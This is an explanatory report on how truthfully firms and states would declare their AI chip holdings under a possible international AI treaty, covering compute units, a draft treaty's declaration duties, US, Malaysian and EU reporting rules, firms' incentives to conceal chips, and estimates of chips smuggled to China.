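# Whether firms and states would truthfully declare their AI chip holdings

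## What is a truthful declaration of AI chips?

A declaration of AI chips is a formal statement by a firm or state of how many AI chips it holds, of what type, and where. Several proposals for an international limit on AI development begin with these declarations, on the grounds that nobody can limit the use of computing hardware without knowing where it is. No such limit is in force. If states agreed on one, inspectors would start from lists the chips' owners had written, and much of what followed would depend on whether those lists were true.

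### AI chips and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Both jobs consist largely of calculations that can be done at the same time, which these chips do far more efficiently than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs far more than one chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, takes "large-scale" use to mean thousands of chips running for several months.

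AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can do per second. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's cumulative stock of AI chips had exceeded 15 million H100e by January 2026.

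US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) made a TPP below 21,000 one of the conditions for considering exports of a chip to China case by case.

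The two methods give the same total for most chips, since a chip that works on numbers half as long usually does twice as many operations. For the exceptions, two honest owners could report different totals for identical hardware. Declaring the model and number of chips avoids this problem, because the recipient can calculate the total.

Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central body that had tracked them. Their paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposes first locating the chips through owners' reports and physical inspection, then monitoring them. The first full count is the baseline inventory, and inspectors would check every later purchase, sale or loss against it.

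Makers ship new chips so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small share of the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that old chips still matter because the danger comes from the number of chips outside monitoring, whatever their share. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can train the same model whether the rest of the world holds one million chips or a hundred million.

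### The duty to declare in one draft treaty

That paper, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty is meant to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers think this work is likely to end in human extinction, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft is a useful example even for readers who don't share their view of the danger, since any limit that rests on counting chips would need a clause much like theirs.

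The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The duty to declare applies to any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100e. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore qualify. A set with more memory than 16 H100s also qualifies, whatever its speed.

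Anyone who holds a covered cluster reports it to the domestic authorities. Each state then files a register with the treaty's technical body within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and updates it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. International verifiers would therefore see what each state had declared. According to the commentary, they "will likely also require access" to the individual reports that holders filed with their governments.

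The number 16 comes from calculating how long a cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at half utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, so they would take about 63 million seconds, or two years. At full utilisation they would take one year. The same calculation for other cluster sizes shows how quickly the risk grows, and Scher and colleagues based their timetable for registering clusters on it.

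| Cluster size (H100e) | Days to reach 10²² operations | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 | 11,691 | Never |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold at that level would cover very few private individuals, and owning a few old games consoles would not trigger it. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They present the 16-H100 threshold as a best guess, which the technical body might later cut to 8.

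A declaration can only be true relative to definitions like these, and some of them are still imprecise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave the exact wording to an annex. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts a chip only if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its TPP divided by its surface area is at least 4. The same declaration of borderline chips could therefore be true under one definition and false under another. Lowering the threshold from 16 to 8 would also make many complete registers incomplete.

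### Correct and complete

Baker and colleagues ask that a declaration be correct, meaning that everything stated in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. International nuclear inspectors use the same two terms for states' accounts of their nuclear material.

Suppose a firm called Tern Compute owns 10,000 H100s, with 6,000 in one data centre, 2,500 in another and 1,500 in a hall it rents across town. Tern declares only the first two sites, giving the correct address, chip model, chip count and serial numbers for each. An inspector who checked every line would find no errors. The declaration is still false, because Tern had a duty to list all its covered clusters and, by signing, claimed that there were no others. The 1,500 undeclared chips could reach the draft's 10²⁴ ban threshold in about eight days at half utilisation.

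An inspector can test whether a declaration is correct with the list and access to the buildings on it. Testing whether it is complete requires evidence from outside the list, such as the chip maker's sales records. The chance of detecting a false declaration depends in large part on how well such evidence links chips to their owners. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task, with one part covering data centres that verifiers already know about and another covering clusters elsewhere.

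A declaration can also include every site but describe one incorrectly. Suppose Tern lists all three sites but reports 500 chips in the rented hall instead of 1,500, or reports them as an older, slower model. One visit to the hall could expose the error.

A declaration that overstates holdings is also false. If Tern owned 8,500 chips and declared 10,000, no chip would escape monitoring that day, but all later checks would rely on an inflated baseline inventory. Inspectors who found 8,500 chips could not tell whether 1,500 had gone missing or had never existed. An inflated national total would also mislead rivals about what the country could do.

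### From the data hall to the treaty body

Between the chips and the treaty body stand several parties, each relying on what the one below has reported.

The data-centre operator runs the building and supplies the power and cooling, often for machines that belong to somebody else. It knows how many racks it houses and how much electricity they draw, but it may well not know which chips are in a tenant's servers. It can make a false declaration by unknowingly repeating a tenant's false statement, or by lying on the tenant's behalf.

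The chip owner has the invoices and serial numbers, so it is in the best position to declare its holdings accurately or to misstate them. Even an honest owner can get the count wrong. Some chips are out for repair, and others are still in crates, since Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take additional time to come online. Under the MIRI draft, chips in the same place count whether or not anyone has switched them on, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. An owner who counts only working machines will therefore understate its holdings in good faith.

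Many AI developers rent chips rather than buy them, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power that developers use from what they own. Baker and colleagues propose that both owners and users report, with ownership and use listed separately. Without that distinction, a cloud company and its customer could each declare the same 5,000 chips, and the national total would be 5,000 too high even though neither had lied.

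The government adds up the reports and files the register. It can falsify the register by removing entries that firms made honestly, or by omitting its own chips, such as those in a military laboratory, which no firm would have reported. It can also err by failing to find owners who never reported their chips. The draft makes each state responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction, so a cloud company with data centers in five countries would appear in five registers, and no one government would necessarily see all its chips.

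The treaty body holds no chips, so its most likely mistakes are clerical, such as removing a shipment from one country's register before adding it to another's. Officials could also plausibly ignore a discrepancy that is politically awkward, because in the draft the technical body answers to an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto over the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues would let both countries keep checking independently, which limits the harm that ignoring a discrepancy could do.

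A false statement at any of these points is repeated in the declarations that rely on it. If Tern's declaration is false and a government copies it into its register, the register is false even though the government didn't lie.

### Lying, refusing, filing late and not knowing

Chips outside monitoring are equally dangerous to the treaty no matter why they are missing from the register, but the reason matters a good deal when deciding how to respond.

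A declarer lies when it knows its true holdings and states something else. It can also refuse to declare anything, but other states can see that it has refused. Baker and colleagues point out that those states could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure. Lateness is also visible, but its cause may not be. A register that misses the 120-day deadline may mean that a ministry is overworked or that a government is stalling, and only the length of the delay will help to show which. Even a register filed on time goes out of date between filings, though the draft narrows that gap by requiring 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips.

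Ignorance is the hardest case, because a declaration that omits chips the state doesn't know about looks the same as one that omits chips it is hiding. Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that domestic authorities have accidentally overlooked from those that a state has deliberately concealed, and their timetable implies that many will be overlooked. Owners should all have reported by about day 100, and the first register is due at day 120, but the timetable allows two years to find clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. Even an honest state's first register would therefore probably be incomplete. Finding an undeclared cluster of 40 chips in a university basement in the sixth month would be weak evidence of bad faith. A missing cluster of 10,000 would be much stronger evidence, because the authorities should have had it on record from the first day.

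The draft obliges each state to locate its clusters as well as report them, so ignorance is not a full excuse. A government that deliberately avoided looking for clusters would be in breach even if every official who signed the register believed it was accurate, though the breach would be hard to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest that failure to report a violation could be a sign of complicity, because a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own premises or territory before international verifiers do. This inference is reasonable for a large data centre but weak for a small cluster, which a government might not report either because it missed the chips or because it was covering for their owner.

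## What must firms and governments already report about AI chips?

Today's reporting rules require much less than the MIRI draft, which would make everyone holding a cluster above 16 H100e declare it. The United States came closest to this in 2023, with an executive order on very large clusters that lasted less than fifteen months. Its newer rules require little of chip owners, but sellers must report some shipments and find out who will use the hardware. Malaysia, which hosts many data centres equipped with American chips, is planning a disclosure law.

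These rules are too new, or ended too soon, to show how often firms lie, but they show which demands firms resisted and how little a government may know about the chips on its territory when nobody has to report them.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | What the report contains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Holders of clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre (about 100,000 H100s) | Existence, location, total computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
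| Proposed US rule (September 2024) | Developers and holders of clusters | The same capacity, with faster links | Activities and plans for the next six months, every quarter | Never adopted |
| US shipment reports (November 2026) | Exporters | Shipments to US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Product, quantity, TPP, date, destination, parties | In force |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip suppliers, using information from data centres | More than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) for a company from China or another restricted country | An application for a licence | In force |
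| Malaysian disclosure law | Data-centre operators | Chips under US export control | Number of chips imported, electricity use | Bill expected in 2027 |

### The American duty to report large clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). Each report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Because the requirement covered existing clusters as well as new ones, a complete first round of reports would have produced a baseline inventory, though only of the very largest sites.

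The Commerce Department was to decide which clusters counted, and the order set a provisional test until then. The machines had to be in one data centre, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. The order did not specify the length of the numbers used in those operations. Meeting the test would take about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but roughly 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. One firm with 70,000 H100s could therefore have reported them while another with the same number reported nothing, without either lying.

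Even on the stricter reading, Tern Compute would have had nothing to report for its 10,000 chips. On the 16-bit reading, a company with 400,000 H100s spread evenly over five separate data centres would also have had nothing to report, since each site would have fallen short of the threshold. The reports would also have been hard to check. A chip maker's invoices list models and quantities, but the order required only a total for computing power, so an official would have had to work out the number of chips from that total.

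The order treated the use of chips separately from their ownership, as Baker and colleagues later proposed. It told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to give the same information to the American provider, which would then have passed it to the government.

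In September 2024 the department proposed making the cluster reporting duty a regular one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. They would have reported every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The proposal would have kept the capacity threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second but raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second, so large clusters with slower links would no longer have been covered, according to another law firm, Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

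The proposal had two features that a treaty might copy. First, firms would have reported their plans for the next six months, so officials would have known about a big cluster before it was built. Plans can change, though, and a firm whose chips arrived late would have filed an honest report that turned out to be wrong. Second, BIS would have sent follow-up questions to each firm that notified it. A firm would find it harder to keep up a false number through a series of answers about the same buildings than to report it once.

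Neither feature came into use. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. BIS never adopted the proposed rule. The duty ended because the government changed, so its end is not evidence that firms refused to comply. But an accurate inventory costs money and staff time, and a company that expects a future reporting duty to lapse at the next election has less reason to pay for one.

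### Reports from the sellers

Export rules, which decide who may buy American chips, also impose reporting duties on the firms that make and sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and required them to report on some of their newer customers. The January 2026 rule on sales to China indirectly requires exporters to track their American sales. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, so an exporter must know how many of those chips it has sold for American use to show that it meets the cap.

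The most detailed reports are required by an interim rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to buyers barred from having them. A shipment needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must then report it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports are due by the first business day of the following month. They must give the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

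The exporter's report is close to what a treaty inspector would want. It gives the exact model and number of chips, which the 2023 order did not require, and the exporter has already sold the chips, so it has less to gain than their owner from miscounting them. Suppose Tern had an American parent and its rented hall were in Malaysia. If Tern bought 1,500 H100s for the hall in December, BIS would know by the first business day of January. If Tern later left those chips out of a declaration, the declaration would contradict a report BIS already had.

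The reports cover a small part of the world's stock, however. They begin in November 2026, so they leave out the millions of chips already delivered, and they cover only five countries. They also record transactions, so working out what a firm holds today would require adding up years of shipments and subtracting losses and resales. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, too recently for anyone outside the government to judge their accuracy. The Bureau of Industry and Security still warns that its instructions may change for the reports a firm must file to qualify for a licensing exclusion.

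### Data centres that will not name their customers

The main purpose of the November 2026 rule is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides a restricted company with more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Separate data centres that work as a single pool count together towards the threshold.

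This limit is less than a hundredth of the one in the 2023 order, but it applies only if a data centre has customers from restricted countries. A data centre with 200,000 H100s would not trigger the licence requirement if all its customers came from unrestricted countries. To apply the rule, a supplier has to know who rents the chips, and only the data centre can provide that information.

Under the rule, suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or firms in restricted countries own or control any of those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)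 adds that the supplier can avoid the presumption by resolving the doubt before going ahead.

Baker and colleagues suggested that states could treat a refusal to declare as a sign of a violation, and this provision applies the same idea to companies. It treats a data centre that never asked its customers who owned them the same as one that asked but won't disclose the answer, which gives operators a reason to find out.

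The presumption has two weaknesses as a way of getting truthful declarations. First, it applies when a data centre says nothing, so an operator can satisfy it with a false list of customers until somebody checks the list. Second, the penalty is mostly the loss of future supplies. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a data centre that already served restricted companies on a large scale has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may face restrictions on later exports. Such restrictions would immediately hurt an operator that needs new American chips every year, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

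An honest operator may also struggle to tell what it must report. The deadline applies to data centres providing a "significant volume" of computing power, but A&O Shearman notes that the rule never defines the phrase, although 12 million TPP would be a reasonable guess. The rule is also unclear about recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user. Chips used only for these systems are exempt if the supplier files a report giving the customer, the total TPP and the checks it made. But Katten found that, under the rule's preamble, operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days.

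### How the industry has responded

Firms have had only weeks to react to the November rule, so their lawyers' published advice is the best early sign of how they will behave. The law firm Katten advises data centres to track the computing power they give to each group of related customers across linked sites, and to write audit rights into their contracts. Firms that follow this advice will have much of the information they would need to declare their chips truthfully. Complying with a treaty would then cost them less.

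BIS also used the rule to spell out what it says an older restriction has always meant. On that reading, a licence was already required if a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half the computing power. BIS has invited firms that read the restriction more narrowly to disclose their violations. The advice on disclosure is more guarded, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. This is ordinary legal caution and is not evidence that any particular firm has broken the rules, but it shows that a company's advisers treat an honest admission as a legal risk to weigh beforehand.

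The law on penalties explains part of the caution. According to an advisory on Mondaq (2026), most US export controls impose strict liability, so a firm can be in breach without knowing or intending it. Knowledge makes the penalty heavier, however. Under that system alone, a data centre that investigates its tenants and finds a problem may be worse off than one that never looked, unless it reports what it found. The November rule counters this incentive by making ignorance risky too. According to the same advisory, many operators who only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls were not their concern. If so, they would have few records to start from.

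Some firms may dispute that they have a duty to report. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but it has now issued a rule without it. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027. A company that thought the rule unlawful might well answer its questions as narrowly as it could.

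The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would direct BIS to require a way of tracking the location of exported advanced chips. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that its members were committed to complying with export controls but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on the chips. A firm can accept a duty to report where its chips went and still oppose a device that tracks them.

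The United States has also offered foreign data centres faster access to American chips in return for information. Under a scheme that began in October 2024, BIS could approve data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the review could require detailed information about an operator's customers and security, and that the host country also had to give assurances. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme.

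### Malaysia's missing import records

In November 2026, companies did not need a licence to bring AI chips into Malaysia, and data centres did not have to tell the government who their end users were. Data centres account for a large part of the country's economic growth, and people in the industry estimate that about half of their 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

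Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. In the directive that introduced the permits, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) warned that a false declaration could lead to enforcement under the Strategic Trade Act. But exit permits are a weak check without a record of entry, because officials who don't know that 5,000 chips arrived have no reason to ask where they went.

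In early November 2026 Malaysia came under pressure over Speedmatrix, the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of diverting AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, at first said he could not see which law would allow an investigation if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own data centres. Malaysia did not require firms to declare chips on arrival, so there was no declaration that could have been false.

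On 12 November the minister announced that data centres would be required by law to disclose information including their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they imported. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that he narrowed the chip requirement later that month, so operators will have to declare only chips that fall under US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

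The narrower duty is easier on operators, whom the minister was urging to carry on with their projects. But even if every operator told the truth, Malaysia's list would be incomplete by the standard of the MIRI draft, because it would omit chips too weak for American controls, however many an operator held in one building. And since Washington decides which chips are controlled, a change in American rules could add chips to a Malaysian operator's declaration or remove them, even if its chips had not moved.

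"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies buying Nvidia's AI chips, so that his officials could set up records and see whether equipment was later shipped elsewhere. The ministry also had no details from operators about their Chinese customers.

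Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, thought this gap was understandable. He told reporters that no one had previously required operators to disclose their customers, and that confidentiality agreements prevented most of them from doing so. Operators that only supply the building and the power often can't see who ends up using the chips. Tan recommended a secure, confidential channel through which the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information.

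An operator that has promised its tenant confidentiality must break either the contract or the disclosure rule, unless the law expressly overrides the contract or the contract allows disclosure to the authorities. Many of the operators who stay quiet in 2027 may therefore have nothing of their own to hide. A government can remove that excuse fairly easily by making the duty to report prevail over private agreements and by keeping the answers confidential, though operators would still have to trust it to protect what they report.

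Nvidia already obtains some of this information. The Straits Times reports that the company requires its cloud partners to provide certain details about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. In November 2026, Nvidia therefore had a contractual right to information about Malaysian data centres that Malaysia's trade minister had not yet collected.

### What data centres report about energy

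Governments have more experience of asking data centres about electricity than about chips. An EU regulation of 2024 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year on their energy and water use, among other things. It does not require them to count their AI chips, but a site could reach the threshold with only about 400 H100s, since a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts. The European Commission and national governments must keep the figures for each site confidential, and the public sees only combined results. A chip register could offer firms the same confidentiality, although a rival state would be unlikely to accept combined results as proof that no chips had been left out.

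The United States tried something similar with cryptocurrency miners. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered them to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that bypassed the usual public comment period. A mining company, Riot Platforms, and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in federal court in Texas and won a temporary order against the survey in February. The agency then agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had already received. The case shows that firms can quickly end a reporting duty by suing, and that those that had already answered gained nothing by complying. But the dispute was largely about procedure, so it doesn't show that miners would have refused a survey introduced in the normal way.

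### What firms volunteer and what governments exchange

Companies volunteered some of the best-known chip counts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in January 2024 that his company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. Elon Musk's AI company xAI publicised its cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. Companies choose which figures to release and when, and these figures help to attract investors and staff. They are given in round thousands, often describe a target, and seldom include a breakdown by site. Such an announcement could still embarrass a firm that later declared far fewer chips, but it could not show that a declaration was complete.

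Governments share even less with one another. No two states are publicly known to exchange figures on the AI chips they hold, and the November events suggest that even friendly governments find it hard to share records about particular companies. Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several firms, including Megaspeed. In December, Malaysia was still asking Washington for its list of buyers. Exporters' monthly reports should soon give BIS much of the information the minister wants about chips going to American companies in Malaysia.

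The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI that includes a channel for incidents. Neither has publicly said that the talks will cover how many chips each side has.

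## Why would a firm hide or overstate its chips?

A firm's chip declaration may reach several audiences. Rivals, landlords and customers could use the figures against the firm, and a prosecutor could find evidence of an offence in them, but investors might reward a bigger number. Whether the firm is tempted to understate, overstate or say nothing depends largely on who it expects to see the declaration.

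### What a chip count gives away

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. How well a chip count fits that definition depends on who reads it.

Rivals would probably learn the most from a firm's declaration. Chip models and purchase dates show roughly what a firm pays for each calculation, since older chips use more electricity for the same work. The size of the largest connected site shows how big a model the firm could train. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 50,000 H100s at half utilisation perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. A rival who learned that a site had received that many chips in March could guess the scale of a model due in the autumn.

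A landlord could use the declared figures to seek a higher rent in a lease negotiation. Tern Compute, the imaginary firm with 10,000 H100s, keeps 1,500 of them in a rented hall. Those 1,500 chips would have cost about $47 million at 2025 prices, and Tern would lose income for every day it spent moving them. A chip supplier knows what it sold to Tern, but not what Tern bought elsewhere. If Tern declared only Nvidia chips, Nvidia would learn that Tern has no alternative in place.

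Baker and colleagues propose separate figures for chip ownership and use, which would show how much capacity a cloud company has failed to rent out. Any customer who saw this would ask for a discount, so the company would have a reason to hide its idle chips.

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, locations and times, according to Smith's Stanford University course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The researchers attributed this to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information. A chip declaration would require firms to disclose much the same kinds of detail.

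But some of this information is already public. Nvidia reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's own commentary, and uses estimated prices to work out how many chips were sold. Nvidia has also disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Meta and xAI have announced their own chip counts, so a competitor would learn little from a company-wide total for either, but much more from a breakdown by site, date and customer. Competitors could learn something even from the total for a small private firm like Tern.

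### What firms asked for when a duty loomed

In October 2024 three American business groups commented on the proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports on large clusters. They wanted less frequent reports and better protection for the contents, but none of them asked BIS to drop the reporting requirement.

The proposal already treated the reports as confidential business information. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked BIS to exempt it explicitly from freedom-of-information requests and to find a safer channel than email. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, cited recent breaches of government-held information and wanted the reports kept in an isolated computer system. Both groups worried that outsiders might steal or request the reports once the government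 had them.

The groups also objected to the time that reporting would take. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, or 333 hours each, and all three groups thought this was too low. Even ten times that estimate would be about two full-time employees per company. A firm with 100,000 H100s, which cost roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices, would probably not hide them to save two salaries. Paperwork could matter more to a firm near the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips.

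Letters to a regulator are imperfect evidence of motive, because their writers want concessions and have reason to sound cooperative. Lobbying over the European Union's data-centre reporting rules is more revealing. The first draft of the rules provided only for publishing combined figures. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed the same article, which classed all information on individual sites as commercially confidential. The Commission added it almost word for word, according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026).

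People close to the Commission said officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures for each site became public. But even with confidentiality guaranteed, only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. These figures suggest that confidentiality alone won't produce a complete register. They don't prove concealment, because operators may have overlooked a new duty.

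The promise of confidentiality may not last, either. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission in May 2026 to remove the confidentiality clause. A firm deciding what to declare has to consider who might be able to read it in five years.

### Secrets that belong to customers

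A cloud company also holds its customers' secrets. If an AI developer rents 20,000 chips for a training run it hasn't announced, an accurate report of who is using those chips would reveal the run. The developer might well take its business to a provider in a country that doesn't require such reports.

Having to report future plans makes this worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told BIS that preparing the cluster reports would involve the teams that forecast customers' computing needs. A cloud company's plans for the next six months depend partly on guesses about what its customers will do, and those customers may have shared their intentions in confidence.

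BIS now expects exporters to keep records of foreign data centres' customer checks, according to National Law Review. A chip supplier may therefore also see some details of those customers, which it could use to find buyers for its own products.

Contracts can forbid disclosure outright, as they do for most Malaysian operators. But a confidentiality duty usually covers who is using the chips, and an owner can often report how many it has without naming a tenant. Tern could declare its 10,000 H100s without breaching such a duty. Confidentiality is a stronger excuse where one customer occupies a whole site, because the site's chip count is then also the customer's.

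### Chips that their owners should not have

Some owners have a stronger reason to stay silent, because their chips reached them in breach of US export controls. The controls forbid anyone from knowingly buying or using illegally exported goods. An owner that declares such chips with their serial numbers gives investigators evidence against itself and a way to identify the original buyer.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. The figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

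Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same quantity. One, the diversion estimate, starts where chips leave legitimate supply chains. The researchers added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e, then reduced the total because some allegations might be false or overstated. Next, they scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%.

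For the resale estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of grey-market sellers inside China in 2024, which they put at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, put at 204 to 12,000. They then added an allowance for chips that end users imported without going through a dealer. For both estimates, they ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

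| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion out of legitimate supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed chips, and neither had been proven when Epoch AI wrote. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, although only $510 million worth are explicitly described in the indictment as having reached China. The other involves Megaspeed,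 the Singapore company under scrutiny in Malaysia. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its data centres.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the resale side of its own estimate. Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records can disagree because they classify goods differently.

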